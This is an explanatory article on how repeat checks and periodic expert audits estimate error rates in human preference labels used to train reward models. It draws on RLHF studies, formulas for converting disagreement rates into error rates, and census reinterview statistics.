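# Repeat Checks and Expert Audits for Finding Bad Human Preference Labels

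## What makes a preference label low-quality, and what can a disagreement rate tell?

A preference label is a person's recorded choice of the better of two responses to one prompt. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people called annotators to supply these labels, then use them to train the models toward answers that people like. The work is repetitive and often difficult, and some annotators submit careless or wrong labels because they are tired or lack expertise. Teams can estimate how many labels are bad with two checks. In a repeat check, an annotator judges the same pair again, and the team compares the two answers. In an expert audit, a specialist in the subject periodically reviews a sample of an annotator's labels. Each check produces a disagreement rate, which needs careful interpretation as a measure of quality because people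 disagree with themselves and with one another for several reasons, not all of which are faults.

### From a choice to a reward model

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies why annotators disagree, using MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons. In one comparison, the prompt is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" and the annotator picks one of two responses. The first takes 356 words to go through a numbered list of factors, starting with style. The second is 53 words long and makes the answer depend on the wearer's taste.

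*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of just over 40,000 pairs of responses. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better, and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could also reject both responses. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed experience as software engineers. For each pair, the team kept the three labels that agreed best and dropped the pair if those labels were more than two points apart, regardless of what caused the disagreement.

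Developers use the surviving labels to fit a reward model, a model that gives each response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write for a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_1))}{\exp(r(x,y_1)) + \exp(r(x,y_2))}$$

where r is the score and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y₁. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training moves the scores so that the recorded choices become more probable. If annotators keep choosing responses like the 356-word one, the scores of long, itemised answers rise, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the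 same pairs, so a wrong label does its damage either way.

The scale and order of these steps have changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe as having three steps, with 33,000 prompts in the reward-model stage. Later recipes have many more stages, and much of their reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a program can verify. They still use preference-based reward models for general requests, such as the necklace question, whose answers a program can't verify.

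### Four causes of disagreement

Suppose that two labels on the necklace pair differ. They may come from two annotators, or from one annotator in two different weeks.

One of the labels may be a slip, made when the annotator clicked the wrong button or picked without reading. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, count a label as an error when the annotator assigned it for an invalid reason, and Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, give sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and interface trouble as examples. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, describe a clear case. A user had called board games a great idea for a date and wanted other suggestions, but the label favoured a response that proposed board games again over one that proposed dancing, hiking and cooking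 together. Liu and colleagues treat every inattentive label as a fair coin toss, which is convenient but may be too optimistic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift a person's labels in a consistent direction, in which case a tired annotator's errors would not be random.

An attentive annotator may also choose differently the second time because the preference is weak. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people judge pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden, and favoured the same response in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where the first verdict had been "much better" and 58.6% where it had been "slightly better". This gap is in the expected direction, but with 46 and 29 pairs it is only about 1.4 standard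 errors. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other response. A preference can also be weak because both responses are bad. Yeh and colleagues found many pairs in which both were harmful or irrelevant, and an annotator who must choose between two such responses can do little more than pick at random.

The third cause produces consistent errors. Suppose the long necklace response also falsely claimed that sterling silver never tarnishes, and the project's guidelines rank accuracy above detail. An annotator who mistakes length for quality will choose that response today and again next month. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this mistake among the common sources of error in preference data, along with favoring fluent but wrong answers. Missing knowledge has the same effect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports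 prompts for which people without domain expertise could not easily tell which response was better.

Finally, the two labels may reflect different tastes. If neither response contains a false claim and the guidelines don't cover length, one person may want the list and another the short answer, and both are right. Zhang and colleagues found opposed preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and in 24% of the pairs in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. In the samples of these pairs that they classified by hand, differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Prompts open to more than one reading played a part in about a fifth of each.

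Of these causes, slips and mistaken standards make a label bad. A weak preference makes a label uninformative, which is a problem for training but not the annotator's fault. A label that records a real difference of taste is good, even if most annotators disagree with it. Whether a label reflects a mistaken standard or a taste depends on the guidelines. An annotator who always prefers more detail is making an error if the guidelines call for brevity, but is expressing a taste if they don't mention it. If the guidelines don't settle which response in a pair is better, neither choice can be counted as an error.

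How common each cause is remains uncertain. Xu and colleagues conclude from the work of Zhang and colleagues that fewer than a quarter of disagreements are pure annotation error. That reading is loose, because the category covers flaws in the responses, such as invented facts, that annotators either overlooked or weighed differently. The categories also overlap, and the researchers who assigned them agreed only moderately with one another. A study of disagreements also can't detect a mistake that all the annotators share.

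Yeh and colleagues compared the labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset, with the scores of eight strong reward models. For 7.1% of the labels, all eight models scored the rejected response higher. They then had three people judge a sample of the data. Where all eight models and most of the three people disagreed with the original label, 64% of the cases were mislabelled. Where the three people split, mislabelling accounted for only 2% of cases, and differences in criteria, thresholds and taste accounted for nearly all the rest. The sample was small, at 160 pairs, but the difference is large. A label is much more suspect when models and people agree against it than when careful readers disagree about the pair.

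### Careless rate, error rate and disagreement rate

Liu and colleagues model an annotator with one number, the care rate η, which is the share of labels given with attention. The careless rate is 1 − η. The error rate e is the share of labels that differ from the answer the guidelines call for, where there is such an answer. People easily confuse the careless rate with the error rate, which puts them off by a factor of two even in the simplest case.

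If an annotator with a careless rate of 20% produces 1,000 labels, 200 of them are coin flips. About half of those flips match the choice the annotator would have made with care, so only about 100 labels, or 10%, differ from it. In general, the share that differs is (1 − η)/2, where η is the fraction of labels made with care. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that puts "preference noise" above 20% in many datasets. If that figure means wrong labels, and coin-flipping produced them all, then more than 40% of the labels were careless.

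A disagreement rate depends on whose answer each label is compared with. The self-disagreement rate d is the share of repeated pairs on which annotators reverse their own choice. The audit disagreement rate D is the share of audited pairs on which the annotator and the expert choose differently. The table compares two imaginary annotators, assuming that every pair has a right answer, careful choices stay the same when repeated, nobody remembers earlier answers, and the expert is always right.

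| | Flips a coin on 20% of pairs, otherwise right | Always attentive, holds a wrong standard that decides 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rate | 20% | 0% |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Self-disagreement rate | 18% | 0% |
| Audit disagreement rate | 10% | 10% |

The coin-flipping annotator gives the careful answer with probability 0.9 each time, so two answers differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. The two annotators produce the same number of bad labels, so the audit cannot distinguish them, but the repeat check separates them completely.

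Even careful annotators waver, which can make the careless rate calculated from disagreements too high. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 32% of the repeated choices did not match. If all of that disagreement came from random choices, the careless rate would be 40%, among people who were judging answers to their own questions. Weak preferences are a likelier explanation for much of the disagreement.

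*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the cause of a disagreement could be identified by checking whether annotators agree with their own earlier labels as well as with one another. If annotators are consistent over time but differ from one another, the item is probably a matter of taste. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the item is ambiguous or the work is poor. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 contested items in each of four language tasks, none of them a comparison of AI responses, and did so again two weeks later. They matched their own earlier label 74.2% of the time and one another's 66.7% of the time. Two researchers then marked items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks bore no significant relation to the agreement rates, and the two researchers agreed poorly with each other. Either the scheme or the researchers'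 judgments could be at fault, so for now the agreement rates alone are not a reliable way to identify the cause of a disagreement.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead went back to the annotators, who had decided whether one sentence follows from another and written a reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether the reasons given by all four annotators made sense. The annotators still accepted 88.6% of their own reasons. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reasons for it. This method gets closer to the cause of a disagreement than just asking for the label again, but it requires a written explanation for every label and a second round of work.

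### Two designs from survey statistics

Both checks are older than language models. Census statisticians have sent interviewers back to the same households since the 1940s, for two purposes. Biemer and Woltman, in *Estimating Reliability and Bias from Reinterviews*, distinguish the test-retest reinterview, which estimates how much answers vary, from the gold-standard reinterview, which estimates how far they are off on average.

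The theory of the test-retest design goes back to a 1964 paper by Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker. Biemer's lecture *Simple Response Variance*, published in 2004, explains it with an analogy very close to Liu and colleagues'. Each respondent has a coin that lands on "yes" with a personal probability P, and tosses it afresh at each interview. The simple response variance is the average of P(1 − P) over the population. The gross difference rate is the share of people whose answer changed, and half of it estimates this variance. The coin-flipping annotator in the table has a P of 0.9 or 0.1 on every pair, which gives a variance of 0.09 and a gross difference rate of 18%. The calculation needs no true answer, which makes the design attractive for preferences, because they typically have no "true label", as Liu and colleagues point out.

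It also requires that conditions be the same on both occasions and that the errors be independent. Biemer doubts that surveys often meet these requirements. Respondents remember what they said and repeat it, or they misread the question in the same way twice. These repeated errors make the answers look more reliable than they are.

In a gold-standard reinterview, the statistician assumes that the second answer is essentially free of error and counts any difference as a mistake in the first. To justify that assumption, a survey office uses its most experienced interviewers and the best mode of interview, and may add probing questions. The classical estimate of bias is the share of "yes" answers in the first round minus the share in the second, so opposite mistakes cancel. An expert audit of preference labels instead counts every mismatch, so its rate includes random slips as well as errors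 caused by mistaken standards.

The assumption that a follow-up is a gold standard is hard to satisfy. Biemer and Woltman examined the race question in a 1998 rehearsal for the United States census, using 40,519 people who had also answered a follow-up survey. If the follow-up was the gold standard, the census form overstated the share of people of more than one race by about three percentage points. But interviewers usually conduct such follow-ups, while the census goes out by mail, and often nobody reconciles the discrepancies. The follow-ups are therefore neither a proper repeat of the census nor a proper gold standard. Biemer and Woltman concede that some people may have no "true race" to measure, and propose using the answer that a preferred method of asking would produce as the standard. In a labelling project, the guidelines define the standard.

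Liu and colleagues compare repeat checks and expert audits of preference labels, which they call self-consistency monitoring and expert-based monitoring. A repeat check shows whether the annotator would give the same label again, assuming they judge the pair afresh. An expert audit shows whether a qualified person would agree with the label, and it assumes that the expert's choice is right. No expert could meet that assumption for the version of the necklace pair that lacks the false claim about silver. The annotator who always picks the longer response, even when it contains the false claim, would give the same label again, but a qualified person would disagree with it.

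## How does asking the same annotator twice measure label quality?

Suppose an annotator has labelled 1,000 pairs of responses over a month. For a repeat check, the team draws 100 of those pairs at random, waits a couple of weeks, and mixes them into the annotator's ordinary work. It hides the earlier choices and swaps the two responses' positions on the screen. It then counts the pairs on which the annotator now prefers the other response. If there are 18, the self-disagreement rate d is 18%. The team can do this without an expert and without knowing which response is better.

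### Why each step matters

Because the repeated pairs are drawn at random, the team can apply the result to the other 900 labels. Repeating only the pairs that look doubtful would probably produce more reversals. Abercrombie and colleagues, for example, repeated only contested items, so their self-agreement figure of 74.2% may be lower than the figure for a whole dataset would be.

The wait between rounds gives annotators time to forget their first answers. Abercrombie and colleagues found two experiments on how long it should be. In 2010, Li and colleagues had annotators match the words of a sentence to those of its translation, then repeat the work after one week, two weeks or a month. Consistency fell steadily as the gap grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found the same in 2017 with ratings repeated after a few minutes to a few days. The decline may be partly due to forgetting, which is the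 purpose of the wait, but some annotators may really have changed their minds, which the team wants to avoid. Abercrombie and colleagues settled on two weeks. Annotators also drop out during a long gap. Of the 30 who began Abercrombie and colleagues' first task, only 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks, and those who come back may be more conscientious than those who don't.

Repeated pairs are mixed into ordinary work without being marked, because annotators might take more care than usual if they knew which pairs were repeats. Annotators also can't see their earlier choices, which they could otherwise copy.

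An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response without reading either one looks perfectly consistent if the responses stay in the same positions when the comparison is repeated. Swapping the sides exposes this habit, because the annotator then reverses every choice.

The team has to define a reversal before counting any. On a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", a change from "A much better" to "A slightly better" leaves the preferred response unchanged, but a change to "about the same" is harder to classify. Counting it as a reversal raises d, and dropping the pair removes the weakest preferences from the sample, so the team should choose the rule in advance and report it.

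### From reversals to an error rate

The self-disagreement rate is not yet an error rate, because a reversal shows that at least one of two answers was wrong without showing which. Getting from one to the other takes some assumptions. Suppose that each pair has a right answer, that the annotator gets every pair wrong with the same probability e, and that a mistake the first time makes a mistake the second time neither more nor less likely. With only two responses to choose from, the answers match if both are right or both are wrong. They differ if exactly one is wrong, which can happen in two orders:

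$$d = e(1-e) + (1-e)e = 2e(1-e)$$

This is a quadratic equation in e with two solutions that add up to 1. The team takes the smaller, on the assumption that the annotator is right more often than wrong:

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

The 18 reversals in 100 therefore imply an error rate of 10%. When the reversal rate d is low, the error rate e is a little over half of d. As d approaches 50%, small changes in d produce large changes in e. A d of 40% gives an error rate of 28%, and a d of 48% gives 40%. Above 50%, the formula has no solution. A reversal rate well above 50% means that the two answers were not independent, and the most likely cause is an annotator who clicks on one side regardless of content.

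The formula's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that every pair is equally error-prone. Suppose two annotators each get 10% of their labels wrong. One loses concentration at random and reverses 18% of repeated choices. The other is always right on 80% of pairs but can't follow the chemistry in the remaining 20%, and guesses. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 10%. Half of the guessed pairs also get a different label the second time, so d is 10% too. The formula converts that d to an error rate of about 5%, half the true figure.

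If the annotator does no worse than a coin flip on any pair, 2e(1 − e) is at least as large as e on every pair, so the overall error rate can't exceed d. It also can't be lower than the formula's value, so a d of 18% means an error rate between 10% and 18%. An annotator with a systematic error does worse than a coin flip on some pairs, so d sets no upper limit on that annotator's error rate.

Weak preferences complicate the estimate in the opposite direction, because they produce reversals without any carelessness. Take the coin-flip model of Liu and colleagues, with its care rate η, and let s be careful self-agreement, the chance that an annotator who is careful both times makes the same choice twice. Both answers are careful with probability η², and then they differ with probability 1 − s. If at least one is a coin flip, they differ half the time. Together,

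$$d = \eta^2(1-s) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\eta^2), \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{1-2d}{2s-1}}$$

When s is 100%, the careless rate 1 − η is exactly twice the error rate from the simple formula. The same number of reversals implies less carelessness when s is lower, as the table shows for two values of d.

| Careful self-agreement (s) | Careless rate if d is 18% | Careless rate if d is 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 40% |
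| 90% | 11% | 33% |
| 82% | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | not possible | 15% |
| 68% | not possible | 0% |

So an annotator who reverses 18% of choices might be careless a fifth of the time or never. A repeat check on one person doesn't show which row applies. The team needs a value for s from elsewhere, for instance by giving the same pairs twice to people it has other reasons to think are attentive. Without that value, the team can still say that this annotator's careless rate is at most about 20%, provided that careless choices are independent coin flips.

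### When the first answer affects the second

Forgetting is rarely complete, and Biemer gives the correction for what remains. Let ρ be the correlation between an annotator's errors on the two occasions. If the amount of random variation is the same both times, the expected rate shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ:

$$d = 2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$$

Suppose that annotators remember and repeat half of their earlier choices, and judge the other half afresh. Only the second half can produce reversals, so the correlation ρ is 0.5. A 10% error rate then yields a reversal rate d of 9% instead of 18%, and a team that ignores the correlation will calculate an error rate of 4.7%. Misreading a prompt the same way twice also lowers d, and a longer wait between the two judgments doesn't prevent that.

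A team that knew ρ could divide it out, but a single round of repeats gives only one measurement for an equation with two unknowns. Repeating some pairs after a day and others after two or three weeks would help a little. If d rises with the gap and then levels off, annotators' memory of their first labels was probably keeping d low at short gaps. If d keeps rising, annotators may be changing their minds, or the work may be changing.

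Changes in the work between rounds can push d up as well as down. Biemer presents a more general formula, from the 1964 paper by Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker, that allows the two rounds to have different amounts of random variation and different average answers. He warns that the bias can then be unpredictable. Suppose an annotator's error rate falls from 20% to 10% with practice. The two answers will disagree in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, of repeats. The simple formula turns this into an error rate of 15%, which is roughly the average of the two rounds but not the rate in either. Revised guidelines distort the estimate more. If the project starts to penalise length between the two rounds, an annotator who follows both versions perfectly will reverse their answer on every pair where the penalty changes which response is better. The team should therefore send out repeats under the original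 guidelines or leave out the pairs that the revision affects.

### Cohen's kappa and the index of inconsistency

Many researchers report repeat agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the largest value which that difference could take. Suppose the team records each choice as left or right and assigns the sides at random, so that each side wins about half the time. Two sets of random clicks would match on half the pairs, and kappa becomes

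$$\kappa = \frac{(1-d) - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 1 - 2d$$

For the annotator with 18 reversals in 100, kappa is 0.64.

Census statisticians use a closely related figure, the index of inconsistency, which is the simple response variance as a share of all the variation in the recorded answers. Biemer explains that its standard estimate equals 1 − κ exactly. Here it is 0.36, so 36% of the variation in the annotator's recorded choices is wavering and the other 64% reflects differences between the pairs. In the coin-flip model with s at 100%, κ is also the square of the care rate, so taking the square root of 0.64 recovers the 80% of labels given with attention.

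Kappa has a drawback for preference labels, because it depends on how the team records each choice. If each pair sets a new model against an old one and the new model wins 80% of the time, coding choices by model instead of by side raises chance agreement from 50% to 68%. The same 18 reversals then give a kappa of 0.44, although the annotator's clicks haven't changed. Comparing kappas across projects requires knowing the coding, and it is simpler to report d alongside kappa.

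### A three-day retest of preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is a useful case for these formulas because its participants compared AI responses. A chatbot had written one response in each pair with access to facts about the participant and the other without. Participants picked the same response in 51 of 75 repeats (68%), so d is 32% and the simple formula gives an error rate of 20%. The study had no right answers, because participants were told to choose purely by which response they would prefer to receive. "Error" here can therefore only mean a departure from the person's own more usual choice.

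With only 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from roughly 57% to 78%, which corresponds to error rates from about 13% to 31%. That range is too narrow because it treats the comparisons as independent, when they came from ten people, some of whom may be more consistent than others. If differences between people accounted for a tenth of the variation in agreement, the interval would widen to about 54% to 82%, with error rates from about 10% to 36%.

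The estimated error rate is 15% when the first choice was a strong preference (73.9% agreement) and 29% when it was a slight one (58.6%). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its reward model only on strong preferences, of which it had 291 after other filtering, and gives the low consistency of slight ones as the reason. The decision is reasonable, but it rests on 29 repeated pairs, and the confidence interval for slight preferences includes a true agreement rate of 75%.

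The researchers also use repeat agreement as a benchmark. Their reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly, which they describe as approaching the test-retest figure of 73.9%. But a model may be able to predict people's choices more reliably than people repeat them, because a retest compares two noisy choices, while a prediction is compared with only one. If every pair were equally error-prone, a model that always picked the response a person usually prefers would be right about 85% of the time. If all the reversals came from pairs on which the person had no preference, it would be right only 74% of the time. The reward model may therefore be almost as accurate as possible or about twelve points short, and a single repeat of each pair isn't enough to tell which.

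### Repeat agreement in other annotation tasks

Few published figures are available for comparison. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the Anthology of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main archive of research on language processing, and found that 56 of its more than 80,000 papers reported annotators' agreement with themselves. That share, under 0.07%, exaggerates the neglect because many of the papers involve no annotation, but 56 is still very few. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out how long the annotators had waited before labeling items again, and most of the rest repeated the items within the same session, when annotators best remember their first answers. Published agreement rates therefore probably overstate how consistent annotators are.

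In their own retest, Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators differed little in consistency. The least consistent of the 16 matched their earlier labels 67.5% of the time and the most consistent 81.5%. The standard deviation across annotators was 4.3 percentage points. Each person repeated 200 items, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, so much of the spread may be due to chance. A repeat check would have been a poor way to rank these annotators. But they all had perfect approval records on the recruitment platform before the study, and a less selected group might differ more.

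Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much steadier judgments in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and each of them saw three pairs a second time with the sides reversed. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. Raters agreed less with each other than with their own earlier ratings. When two people rated the overall similarity of the same pair, their ratings were more than a point apart in about 22% of comparisons.

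The ratings were stable partly because the gap between a pair and its repeat was short. Qiu and colleagues placed at least 12 other items between them and call the delay substantial, but their annotators got through two rounds of just over 40 items each in about an hour, so 12 items may have taken less than ten minutes. The task also helps to explain the stability. Annotators rated how alike two texts are, which depends mostly on the texts themselves, whereas a preference also depends on what the reader wants. With only 24 repeats, the absence of any large change is limited evidence. If 12% of ratings moved by two points or more, a sample of this size would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

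Even an expert can disagree with their own earlier labels when the gap is long and the task is interpretive. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return", three times at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where segments begin, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The reader had invented the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with the categories can't be the reason. The study covers only one person and a task very different from choosing between two chatbot answers, but it suggests that a low repeat rate need not mean a lack of skill or care.

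### Inferring consistency from similar items

Most preference datasets contain no deliberate repeats, so some researchers look for inconsistency in existing annotations. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did this with PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people score items on a 100-point scale instead of choosing between two responses. People scored chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart, which was about one standard deviation of the shifts in a typical annotator's scores.

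By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rate per annotator was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine and not the fault of a few bad annotators.

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret as a self-disagreement rate. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had both the same prompt and the same response, and a person may have good reason to score two different responses differently. The reported gaps are also hard to reconcile. The average across all 683 pairs is given as 23.7 points, but only 136 gaps reach 15 points. Those 136 would have to average more than 58 to produce that figure, yet the 44 that the researchers examined closely averaged 35. Perhaps the columns of their results refer to different sets of pairs.

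Those 44 cases come closest to a true repeat, since the prompt, the response and the model that wrote it were all identical. One annotator scored a chatbot's greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. But the researchers found the 44 by taking pairs with score gaps of 15 points or more and discarding those that weren't identical. This selection included only inconsistent scores, so it can't show how often annotators are inconsistent, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Calculating that rate would also require the number of identical items that annotators scored consistently.

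The cases give some idea of why people waver. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 to "non-attitudes", meaning scores from people who had no real preference to report, and 14 to preferences that people constructed on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind. They attributed four to misreading or confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion. They classified the cases largely by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, which probably explains why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries were labelled non-attitudes. This method would not distinguish a non-attitude from a slip of the mouse on a greeting.

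In PluriHarms, no annotator scored the same prompt twice. The 673 comparisons came from 100 annotators and only seven pairs of prompts. For four of the pairs, the researchers expected the scores to differ, for example because one prompt targeted younger children than the other. The overall 35.7% therefore includes some differences that careful annotators should produce. The three pairs judged equivalent in meaning are more informative. On these, 29.2% of the scores were more than 15 points apart and 16.7% were more than 30 apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different technical language.

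An annotator's scores can change a lot without reversing a preference. If an annotator scores two responses at 80 and 60 one month and at 60 and 40 the next, both scores have dropped by 20 points, but the annotator still prefers the first response. None of these rates can be used in the formula for d.

Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, measure an annotator's consistency without matched items. They give a language model ten examples of comments the annotator labelled offensive or not, and have it predict the annotator's other labels. They score the predictions with F1, which balances missed offensive comments against false alarms, and count the annotator as inconsistent if the score falls below a chosen threshold. The method needs no second round of labelling and no comparison with other annotators, and it can avoid flagging people whose views are unusual but coherent. One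 annotator it flagged had labelled a comment offensive for saying that the government should not control abortion, but had labelled a harsher comment making the same point not offensive.

Predictability is only a proxy for consistency, however. An annotator who consistently applies a subtle standard may be hard to predict from ten examples, while one who always prefers the longer response would be very easy to predict. The results also depend on the language model. When Dutta and colleagues compared different models, both models had flagged between 60% and 68% of the annotators flagged by either. Their main evidence is that a model predicts a group's labels better after the flagged annotators are removed, but this is partly circular because the same model had flagged them for being hard to predict. The method may help decide whose labels to repeat first, but it doesn't estimate how often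 any of those annotators would choose differently if asked again.

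## How does a periodic expert audit measure label quality?

An expert audit brings in another person's judgment, so it can catch an annotator who always prefers the longer response, which a repeat check can't do. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs in a month. The team draws 100 of them at random and gives them to an expert, who picks the better response in each pair without seeing the annotator's choice. If the expert and the annotator differ on 23 pairs, the audit disagreement rate D is 23%. The team repeats the audit the next month with a fresh sample.

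### From the sample to the report

The team samples each annotator's labels separately because a pooled rate can hide one bad annotator. If nine people have a D of 10% and a tenth has a D of 50%, equal samples from all ten give an unremarkable pooled D of 14%.

Audits need repeating because labelers' standards shift as they gain practice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes how OpenAI trained models on people's preferences between summaries, calls this "labeler drift". The researchers occasionally did the comparison task themselves to measure their agreement with each labeler. They also included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and reference summaries in most batches, and tracked how often labelers preferred each kind. That share stayed roughly constant, which is reassuring but weak evidence that standards were stable, since labelers could change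 their minds about many individual pairs without changing the total.

Liu and colleagues allow the expert to be a manager, an inspector or a senior annotator. A senior annotator may be good enough for the necklace question, but a chemistry question needs a chemist. The expert should use the same guidelines and screen as the annotator. Otherwise, some of the 23 mismatches will come from differences in the instructions.

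A second expert then adjudicates the 23 pairs where the annotator and the first expert disagreed, ideally without knowing who made which choice. Suppose the annotator was wrong on 13 and the first expert on 5, and the guidelines don't favour either response on the remaining 5. The team then knows of 13 bad labels in the sample. There may be more, because nobody re-examines the 77 matches, and the annotator and the first expert may have made the same mistake on some of them.

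Finally, the team reports the rate with its uncertainty. For 23 mismatches in 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 32%. A colleague with 15 mismatches in 100 has an interval from about 9% to 23%, so the audit gives little reason to think either is better than the other.

### Should the expert see the annotator's choice?

An expert who is shown the annotator's choice and asked whether it is acceptable may go along with whatever the annotator chose. However, this method is probably faster, and the annotator's written reasons may point out a false claim that the expert would have missed.

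The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate, had trouble with a similar design. It used gold-standard and test-retest reinterviews on separate groups of households. Interviewers reconciled the new answers with the original ones in the gold-standard group, but reinterviewed people independently in the test-retest group. Biemer and Forsman (1992), in *On the quality of reinterview data*, derived inequalities that should normally hold between the two sets of results. They found the sets inconsistent and concluded that the errors were in the reconciled group, which was supposed to be more accurate. A likely explanation is that an interviewer who knows the first answer finds it easier to confirm than to dispute. An expert reviewing preference labels would face the same temptation, although we can't tell from the survey how strong it would be.

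Even moderate deference to the annotator greatly lowers D. If the expert adopts the annotator's choice on half the pairs and judges the other half independently, only the second half can produce mismatches, so a D of 23% falls to 11.5%. An expert who feels obliged to find mistakes may instead overturn defensible choices, raising D.

Teams can get the benefits of both designs by having the expert label blind first and discuss the mismatches afterwards, as long as they calculate D from the blind labels. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) describes a check of this kind, in which two people independently graded AI answers to 125 requests as correct or incorrect, then settled their differences. The reported agreement is based on their original, independent grades.

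It matters whether experts label comparisons before or after discussing them, because discussion changes people's answers a great deal. In the OpenAI summarisation project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Where they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Some of that increase must come from people correcting mistakes, but some may come from people giving way to a more confident colleague.

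### Why flagged labels can't supply the rate

Most teams have some way of flagging suspicious labels, such as those given very quickly or contradicted by other annotators. Sending those labels to the expert is a good way to find errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how common errors are overall.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) shows how much the measured disagreement rate depends on which items the expert checks. Crowdworkers had labelled 1,200 TikTok items as anti-immigrant or not, and a domain expert relabelled 120 of them without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of the sample, with 96% agreement on the 81 items where the crowd was unanimous and 72% on the 39 where it was split. If the team had sent the expert only the split items, it would have reported 28% disagreement instead of 12%. The two people who graded AI answers in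 *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* agreed on 93% of a random sample, but on only 14 of the 24 comparisons outside that sample.

Agreement rates measured on different sets of pairs can't be compared directly. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that a group of expert annotators agreed with another human group on about 70% of 209 pairs, but with an AI annotator, built mainly on GPT-4, on only 64% of 85 pairs. Most of those 85 pairs were chosen because the two human groups had disagreed on them, so the AI may have been much closer to the experts on those pairs than the other human group was.

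A team can still audit every flagged label if it also samples the unflagged ones and weights each group's disagreement rate by its share of the labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are flagged, and the expert disagrees with 30 of them. In a random sample of 100 from the other 950, the expert disagrees with 10. The estimated overall disagreement rate is 5% × 60% + 95% × 10%, or 12.5%. Without the second sample, the team would know only that the expert disagrees with at least 30 of the 1,000 labels.

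### From disagreement to an error rate

D would equal the annotator's error rate e if the expert never made a mistake. Suppose instead that the expert is wrong on a share f of pairs, that every pair has a right answer, and that the expert's errors are independent of the annotator's. With two responses to choose from, the labels differ when exactly one person is wrong:

$$D = e(1-f) + f(1-e)$$

Multiplying out gives D = e + f − 2ef, and solving for e gives

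$$e = \frac{D-f}{1-2f}$$

In a repeat check, annotators in effect serve as their own experts, so f equals e and the first formula gives a rate of 2e(1 − e).

A disagreement rate (D) of 23% is realistic. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries from one baseline model, excluding those where either person was indifferent. The labeler error rate this implies depends on how accurate the researchers were.

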